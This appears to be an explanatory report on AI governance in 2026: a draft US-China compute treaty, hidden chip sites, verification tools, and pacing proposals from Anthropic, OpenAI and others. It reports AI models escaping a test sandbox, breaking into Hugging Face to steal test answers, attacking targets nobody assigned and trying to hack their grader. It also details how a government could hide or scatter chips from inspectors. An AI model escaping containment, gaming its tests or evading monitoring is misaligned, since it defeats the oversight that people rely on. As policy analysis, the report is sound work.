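| Training a new model with more than 10^24 operations | Banned | DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10^23 operations | Banned | Stops major upgrades to open-weight models already in circulation |
| Any other training with more than 10^22 operations | Allowed with written approval from American and Chinese inspectors, using approved methods only | 16 H100s would need about a week to reach 10^22 |
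| Keeping chips equal to more than 16 H100s in one place or network | Allowed only in a declared and monitored facility | 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 |

Many models that existed in 2025 already exceeded these limits. Scher and colleagues set them this low because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, and because better methods will produce more capable models with the same number of operations. Earlier arms treaties also set limits below what countries already had. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, for example, required the great powers to scrap dozens of large warships.

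The draft also restricts research into better training methods for general-purpose AI, ways to spread training across many sites, and more efficient AI chips. Research on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis, could continue. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where they work, and place auditors in some organizations. Monitoring the roughly 5,000 researchers at the top AI companies might be manageable, but a few people with ordinary computers could look for an alternative to today's methods without attracting attention.

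Each country would have 120 days to register its large groups of chips and move them into declared facilities. The coalition would then track new chips from the factory onwards. Inspectors, cameras, and measurements of power and network traffic would show how each facility used its chips, and inspectors could rerun a declared job to see whether it gave the same result. American and Chinese intelligence agencies would continue their own surveillance, and members would offer asylum to whistleblowers.

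If a country suspected a hidden site, it could ask for a challenge inspection, and the host would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours of the Council's approval. But the Council's approval requires consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which inspired this part of the draft, avoids the problem by letting an inspection go ahead unless three-quarters of its council vote against it. Blocking an inspection would look suspicious, but that alone would be weak grounds for accusing a superpower of cheating.

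### How the draft punishes violations

An accused country has five days to explain itself. If the Council finds a violation, it can demand more monitoring, take away chips or call for sanctions. As a last resort, any member may take "protective actions", which include hacking, seizing chips and bombing data centres. A member that does so must publish its reasons and the conditions under which it will stop. The other members promise not to retaliate, and the Council reviews the action afterwards.

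This is a version of MAIM with written rules. A treaty would make threats more predictable, because governments would know in advance what counts as a violation instead of guessing what their rivals will tolerate. It would also give them milder responses to try before using force. These are improvements, but the rules give little protection when the United States and China accuse each other, since neither would vote to condemn itself. One of them would then have to decide alone whether to attack, and a nuclear power might well retaliate despite its promise not to.

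The treaty is designed to be hard to leave. A departing country would have to give a year's notice, hand over or disable its large groups of chips, and accept that others could still attack any later attempt to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues admit that these rules might fail, since North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions. They mention a stronger option, in which American and Chinese officials would install switches that let each country permanently shut down the other's chips.

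Scher and colleagues also acknowledge that the agreement would give up America's lead, forgo some of the benefits of better AI and create powers that authoritarian governments could abuse. They think the alternative is worse, but in 2025 neither government was worried enough to consider such an agreement.

### What an inspector could find

Suppose a government that has signed the treaty hides 1,000 H100s in an ordinary commercial building. Scher and colleagues assume that one H100 can perform about 10^15 training operations per second. The time needed to reach the ban on 10^24 operations with *N* chips is therefore about

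10^24 ÷ (10^15 × *N*) seconds

For 1,000 chips, this is a million seconds, or about 12 days. In a year the site could perform roughly 3 × 10^25 operations, ten times as many as DeepSeek-V3 required.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines what such sites look like from outside. The table combines its findings with the training times in the draft treaty.

| Chips, in H100s | Power | Time to reach 10^24 operations | What an outsider might notice |
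|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | 1.2 days | Cooling towers or other large cooling equipment, unusual for a building of its size |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | 12 days | Cooling units like those of a hospital or hotel |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | 117 days | Nothing distinctive; the chips fit in a 12-metre container |

A satellite would probably miss the site with 1,000 chips. In a test that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, a program that searches satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones. Electricity records would help little, because thousands of data centres may use a megawatt or more, and so do many factories and large hospitals.

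Sales records are more promising, although smuggling makes them less reliable. A thousand H100s would cost about $30 million at 2025 prices, and somebody has to sell, install and maintain them. Koopmanschap and Barten report that researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect investigators could trace many of the others, but that around a million might remain unaccounted for. That would be enough for a thousand sites of this size, but nobody has shown that such sites exist.

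A whistleblower might reveal the site. Inspectors would recognize a data centre as soon as they walked in, and would not have to prove what the chips had done, because the treaty forbids keeping so many in an undeclared building for any purpose. They could probably stop the training run if the tip came on the fifth day, but by the twentieth the finished model might already be somewhere else, even if they seized the chips.

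The draft's timetable reflects this problem. The coalition would register groups of more than 10,000 chips on the first day, more than 1,000 by the tenth day and more than 100 by the hundredth. Each deadline falls at about the time when a hidden group of that size could complete a forbidden training run.

A site ten times as large would be easier to find but might still go undetected. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that a government trying hard could hide a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips. Intelligence agencies may be able to detect more than public research suggests.

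### Which verification tools exist

Inspectors at a declared data centre already know where the chips are, but they have to find out what the chips are doing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) assessed 20 technical methods for monitoring and controlling chips, and found that those a treaty needs most are the least developed. The table includes some of these methods and some from other research.

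| Method | State in late 2026 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | In use | Unreliable for sites below about 10 megawatts |
| Cloud companies' billing records | In use | Leave out chips that owners use themselves |
| Inspectors, cameras and seals | In use at nuclear sites | Inspectors may see secrets, and must first know where the chips are |
| Recognizing training from power use and network traffic | Works when the operator cooperates | Little evidence that it works against deliberate deception |
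| Measuring the electric current to a chip | Prototype | Tested on a single type of chip |
| Counting operations inside the chip | Needs years of research and development | Owners might tamper with the counter |

Software has identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy in cooperative tests, according to Ansari. That may not be accurate enough for a treaty. If the software wrongly flagged 5 percent of permitted jobs, a data centre running 10,000 of them a day would produce 500 false alarms. Anyone cheating would also try to make training look like something else.

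Recent experiments address that kind of deception. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) measured the current flowing into an Nvidia H200 during training, ordinary use of a model and work unrelated to AI. In some of the recordings, training was hidden in a period when the chip was supposedly only serving users. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) works on recording all the data that enters and leaves a group of chips, without requiring both sides to trust the same processor. That matters because the United States and China would each suspect a backdoor in a device the other had made.

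An H100 chip already counts its own operations, but engineers designed the counters to find faults, and an owner could interfere with them. One proposed replacement would spread 10,000 tiny security circuits across less than 1 percent of each chip and stop the chip from working when its licence ran out. Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such features, and another four years to get them into enough chips.

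Ansari argues that this equipment does not have to be tamper-proof, as long as any tampering leaves evidence. The International Atomic Energy Agency takes the same approach with more than 23,000 seals and 1,400 cameras at nuclear sites. If the tools still cannot show what a group of chips is doing, the draft treaty requires the owner to switch the chips off. Inspectors can verify a shutdown with today's methods, but each one would make the treaty more expensive and less popular.

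### Cheaper training and scattered chips

All these methods depend on dangerous AI needing a lot of compute. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year as training methods improve. At that rate, a model that now takes 10,000 H100s to train would take about 1,100 after two years, 120 after four and 14 after six, assuming the same training time. Satellites can usually detect a site with 10,000 H100s, but 14 is below the treaty's limit for unmonitored chips. More efficient chips would make hidden sites smaller still.

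This is why the draft restricts research as well as compute. Progress can also come in sudden jumps. By the same estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed about sevenfold, equal to around two years of ordinary progress. If the research ban failed, the coalition would have to keep lowering its limits until it was monitoring home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider undesirable and perhaps impossible.

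Training across many small sites creates a similar problem. A government could divide 1,000 chips into 63 groups and hide each in a different building. This would be illegal because the draft counts chips working on the same task as one cluster, but inspectors would have to find 63 inconspicuous rooms. With the methods of 2025, chips had to exchange far more data to train a model than to run one, so inspectors could prevent training but still let models run by requiring slow connections. Methods that train well over slow connections would defeat that safeguard and make scattered sites more practical.

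The treaty would also become harder to verify if running existing models were enough to speed up AI research. Inspectors would then have to check what people asked the models to do, which would expose far more private and commercial information than checking for training. In 2025, Scher and colleagues thought that the models of the time could not obviously speed up research in this way. It is no longer safe to assume that models lack this ability, because AI now does a growing share of the research at leading laboratories.

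Tracking new chips should remain feasible longer than finding hidden ones, because few factories can make them. Ansari warns that this concentration may not last much longer than it would take to develop and install the missing tools. Governments could start recording where new chips go before they agree on any limits, since each chip sold without a record adds to the number inspectors might later have to find.

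## Slowing AI development on purpose

By late 2026 no government had agreed to limit how capable AI may become, but several leading developers were asking for what they call pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing more narrowly, as controlling when developers in one country, or worldwide, build AIs above a specified level of capability.

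### Pacing, pauses, bans and delayed releases

| Policy | What developers stop doing | What they can still do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pacing | Advancing faster than safety work | Train better models at a limited speed | A waiting period before a new model may help to build its successor |
| Pause | Training models above some level for a time | Use existing models | The Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter, which asked for at least six months without training anything more powerful than GPT-4 |
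| Ban | Building a certain kind of system, with no end date | Build everything else | The institute's 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence |
| Delayed release | Offering a finished model to the public | Train new models and use the finished one themselves | Anthropic's decision to withhold Claude Mythos Preview |

The call for a ban drew more than 50,000 signatures, including those of five Nobel laureates, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. Some proposals fall between two categories. *Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposes that all developers stop whenever tests find sufficiently dangerous capabilities, which would slow progress in steps. It cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93 percent thought laboratories should pause in that situation.

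A delayed release can prevent misuse without slowing progress, because the developer can still use the unreleased model for its own research. The delay might even speed up progress if the developer gives its researchers the compute that customers would have used.

In Bostrom's example, a developer with a long lead could stop for six months near the end to finish its safety work. Pacing instead spreads the extra time over many models. Most pacing proposals also apply to every developer, because in 2026 no company is far enough ahead to stop for long and keep its lead.

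### The "Pacing the Frontier" statement

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment. The models found a previously unknown flaw that let them reach the internet, then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a test they were taking. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the incident caused widespread alarm inside the laboratories.

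On July 28, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It warns that AI may soon automate AI research, and that capabilities could then grow "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". It adds that society may need more time, but that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories therefore ask the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development, though they do not yet ask anyone to slow down.

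Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, counted 1,224 signatories a day later. They included Dario Amodei and several other founders of Anthropic, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. An early count found 546 names from Anthropic (nearly 10 percent of its staff), 350 from OpenAI (about 3 percent) and 199 from Google (about 2 percent). SpaceX, which owns Elon Musk's AI company xAI, was conspicuously missing.

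Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement as companies. Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the statement's wording and that he had discussed the need for pacing with White House officials, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

The statement leaves out what would trigger a slowdown, how large it should be, who would order it and how anyone would check it. Companies cannot simply settle these questions among themselves. Geoff Penington of OpenAI, who signed the statement, pointed out that a coordinated slowdown raises antitrust problems, since competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products.

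Nate Soares of MIRI welcomed the statement but called it "softpedaling". He wanted it to say that society may need the option to "stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control". Mowshowitz agreed with the sentiment but thought many fewer people would have signed the statement if it had included the word "stop".

Some politicians responded quickly. On August 4, Rep. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, backed the statement, which by then had more than 1,300 signatories (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*, 2026). A month later, in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), state lawmakers called on the laboratories to negotiate a pacing framework immediately and let third parties verify it. The employees had asked the government to build the tools for a slowdown, but the lawmakers,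 who expected AI to advance faster than governments could act, asked the companies to start without waiting for the government.

### Why Amodei changed his position

Amodei told senators in 2023 that an American pause would hand power to adversaries. In September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for slower progress. One of his two reasons was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, a process known as recursive self-improvement.

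Amodei's other reason was the attack on Hugging Face. He described a swarm of AI agents that attacked targets nobody had assigned them, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the program that was grading them. The damage was small because their abilities were limited. He worried that in 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could use a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, to take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

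Amodei still thinks the pause proposed in 2023 "made little sense", because models were then too weak to deceive people or act coherently on their own. Studying them to learn about alignment was like experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. Today's models misbehave in ways researchers can study. He believes that "even an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers use the time well.

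This is a reasonable defence of his timing, though it doesn't show that a pause in 2023 would have been useless. Governments could have used the time to set up the inspections and testing he now wants. His own list of the benefits of pacing includes more time for public deliberation, which did not depend on stronger models.

Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators, such as the testing organization METR, nearly the same access as its own employees. The evaluators check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, much as some bank supervisors work inside banks.
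2. Companies in democracies agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where competition law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. The evaluators also matter for the other two steps, because rivals need to know that a company that promises to slow down has done so.

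### Amodei's proposed rules

The second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, appeared on November 30 and outlined a federal law with five elements (Amodei, 2026). Developers would have to assess the risks of each new frontier model, submit it for testing and admit embedded evaluators. The law would also limit recursive self-improvement and let the government block models whose safeguards had not kept up with their capabilities. States could pass stricter rules in most areas.

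The limit on recursive self-improvement would be a waiting period. Amodei wants to prevent a model from building its successor, which then builds another, without any human understanding the process. He doesn't want to prohibit using AI to speed up calculations and filter data, which companies have done for years. For perhaps 60 to 90 days after finishing a significantly more capable model, a company could not use it to improve the capabilities of future models. Its researchers would have to continue with the older model while others tested the new one. A government agency could extend the wait.

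Amodei's June proposal would have let the government block or reverse a model's release. He now wants the government to be able to block training and internal use too. This would close a large gap, because a model that speeds up AI research or escapes from a test can be dangerous before any customer has used it.

### Anthropic's own delays

Anthropic took three steps of its own. It delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. The company also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before doing capabilities research with any model that advances the frontier. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company would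 postpone training further if necessary.

Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic wanted better protection for its model weights and better alignment before it trained a stronger model. It had also just raised $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). Having public shareholders makes a costly delay harder to justify, although a reputation for caution may also be good for business.

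Outsiders cannot yet tell how much the pause slowed Anthropic. After StanislavKrym (2026) posted the announcement on the forum LessWrong under the title *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, one reader asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining a generation of models and would have spent those weeks refining them anyway. Another thought that an employee would expose such a trick. The embedded evaluators could answer the first reader's question if Anthropic let them publish their findings.

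### What changed and what did not

In 2024 Amodei wanted democracies to build AI quickly and use their lead to set the rules. He now thinks even democracies are building it too fast, and wants their governments to be able to halt development. Anthropic has also begun to give up a little of its lead to work on safety, as people who argued for staying ahead had always said the leader would.

Amodei still considers "stopping or pausing AI development" to be "both infeasible and undesirable", and insists that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he wants to keep the export controls and supports three bills to tighten them. He responds to people who fear that China will catch up by arguing that the United States can slow China down in other ways and is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions.

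Amodei also still believes in what he calls a race to the top, in which a successful and careful company pushes its rivals to become more careful. He tells new employees to let the companies they turned down know which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them. He admits that the strategy works best for the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic's rivals follow it in racing towards superintelligence as well as in improving safety practices, and that even Anthropic's practices are far from good enough.

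### OpenAI's proposed limits

OpenAI also paused frontier training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, an isolated test environment, Heath reported on August 18 in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026). The Center for American Progress wrote in September that OpenAI and Anthropic had both largely restarted training after strengthening their safeguards. That month, Altman supported pacing AI development and accepted that it would have drawbacks, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026).

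On the day Amodei's second essay appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future. They want developers to agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, but a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. They would base the first threshold on whether people can still monitor what models do.

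They propose measuring capability by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the *N* correct words in a passage the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, then

perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*N*)

A model that gives every correct word a probability of 1 in 10 has a perplexity of 10, and better models score lower. Testing every model on the same text would let inspectors compare developers with a single number. But perplexity leaves out much of what makes a model dangerous, such as later training that teaches it to use tools, or thousands of copies working together, so two models with the same score could differ greatly in how well they hack.

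Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that OpenAI did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. OpenAI argues that shared rules are necessary because careful laboratories would otherwise fall behind, and says its own pause in September came "at a real competitive cost". Agreement may be difficult even among American companies. The Information reported in *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* that Altman had taken employees through three pacing proposals that the industry had discussed, and it expected OpenAI to have trouble getting every frontier developer to accept one.

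### The reply that safety needs many years

The AI Futures Project answered Amodei the next day. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, supported the risk assessments, the testing and the embedded evaluators, and liked the idea of a waiting period. Amodei had written that the right choices could make the risks "very small", and had said little about international coordination. But Lifland thinks reducing the risks that far would take many years of slower progress. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so an international agreement is probably necessary.

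Lifland therefore wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China seemed determined to race regardless, American companies would resume, but only as fast as necessary to stay ahead.

The two also disagree about what to limit. Amodei would block a model if its safeguards had not kept pace with its capabilities. Lifland accepts that governments need this power but expects endless disputes over its use, because nobody can yet measure the risks well enough. The AI Futures Project prefers a cap on the compute that companies use for AI research, similar to the common rule in Gan's model. Compute is easier to measure than safety, though a cap would also slow careful companies.

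This stems from a disagreement about how long alignment will take. Lifland doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing how to align superintelligence, even with AI's help. Amodei's hope looks stronger if AI speeds up safety research as much as it speeds up everything else, because researchers would then get more done in each extra month. One commenter whom Mowshowitz quotes thought slowing down was pointless until seeing how much AI agents helped the best alignment researchers.

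### The delays compared with the lead

Amodei estimates that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead over an American rival. It is about 23 percent of a six-month lead over Chinese models, or 12 percent of a twelve-month lead.

Delaying one training run by six weeks delays AI progress by less than that, because Anthropic's researchers keep working and the run that starts in January can use whatever they discover. In Lifland's model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

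A waiting period has a larger effect because it applies to each successive model. If Anthropic kept its 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid progress, AI that fully automates AI research would arrive about two weeks later, and AI that can do nearly all office work about four weeks later. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. The estimates for this longer wait generously assume that the rule begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. All these figures are very uncertain.

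The table compares each delay with a lead of 6 or 12 months. For the waiting periods, it uses the delay to the later milestone.

| Measure | Delay | Share of a 12-month lead | Share of a 6-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's training delay | 2–3 days | Less than 1% | 1–2% |
| 14-day wait | 4 weeks | 8% | 15% |
| 60–90 day wait | 3.5–5 months | 29–42% | 58–83% |
| Amodei's "extra year or two" | 12–24 months | 100–200% | 200–400% |

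The United States could therefore do everything Anthropic has done so far without losing its lead, and could probably adopt the longer waiting period too. But the year or two that Amodei hopes for would use up the whole lead, even by his own estimate of it. If the safety work took five years, the delay would be five to ten times as long as the lead.

These percentages may be too high for two reasons. Chinese developers learn from American models, partly by distillation, so they would also slow down without better models to copy. Tighter export controls might also lengthen the American lead. In Anthropic's hopeful scenario for 2028, the United States is 12 to 24 months ahead, which would be just enough for an extra year or two. But Amodei fears a dangerous swarm within 6 to 12 months, so a longer lead in 2028 might come too late.

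The lead could also be shorter than Amodei thinks. If it is only four months, as some comparisons of open-weight models suggest, the longer waiting period could last nearly as long as the lead, or longer.

### Whether China would slow down too

On September 8, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent rejected pausing AI development, saying, "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." He also said nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead on AI, according to *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026).

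This is a strong objection to a long pause by the United States alone. It is weaker against a short delay, which would leave the United States still ahead, and it does not apply to an agreement under which both countries slow down and can check that the other has done so. Bessent was predicting what China would do, and neither government had publicly offered the other such an agreement. By November he was preparing to discuss shared risks with China, but the Center for American Progress had already warned that his reasoning left it unclear whether Chinese cooperation would change the American position.

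The Center for American Progress thinks China's leaders have a selfish reason to cooperate, since an AI that caused chaos across the country could threaten the Communist Party's rule. China's leaders may worry most that an American company will rush out a model it cannot control. Before the September talks, China's state broadcaster published a post demanding that the United States first prove that any rules would bind its own companies, and calling for audits of Anthropic.

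Amodei's domestic rules would partly meet that demand, so they could help bring about the agreement that Lifland considers necessary. But the tighter export controls he also supports make that agreement less likely, because they deepen China's distrust.

Lifland's plan would test Bessent's prediction directly. But if American companies stopped all AI research for three months while the governments negotiated, and China carried on at full speed, the American companies would lose a quarter to a half of the lead that Amodei estimates. China could also prolong the talks to catch up, so the United States would have to decide in advance how long to wait and what evidence of a Chinese slowdown to accept.
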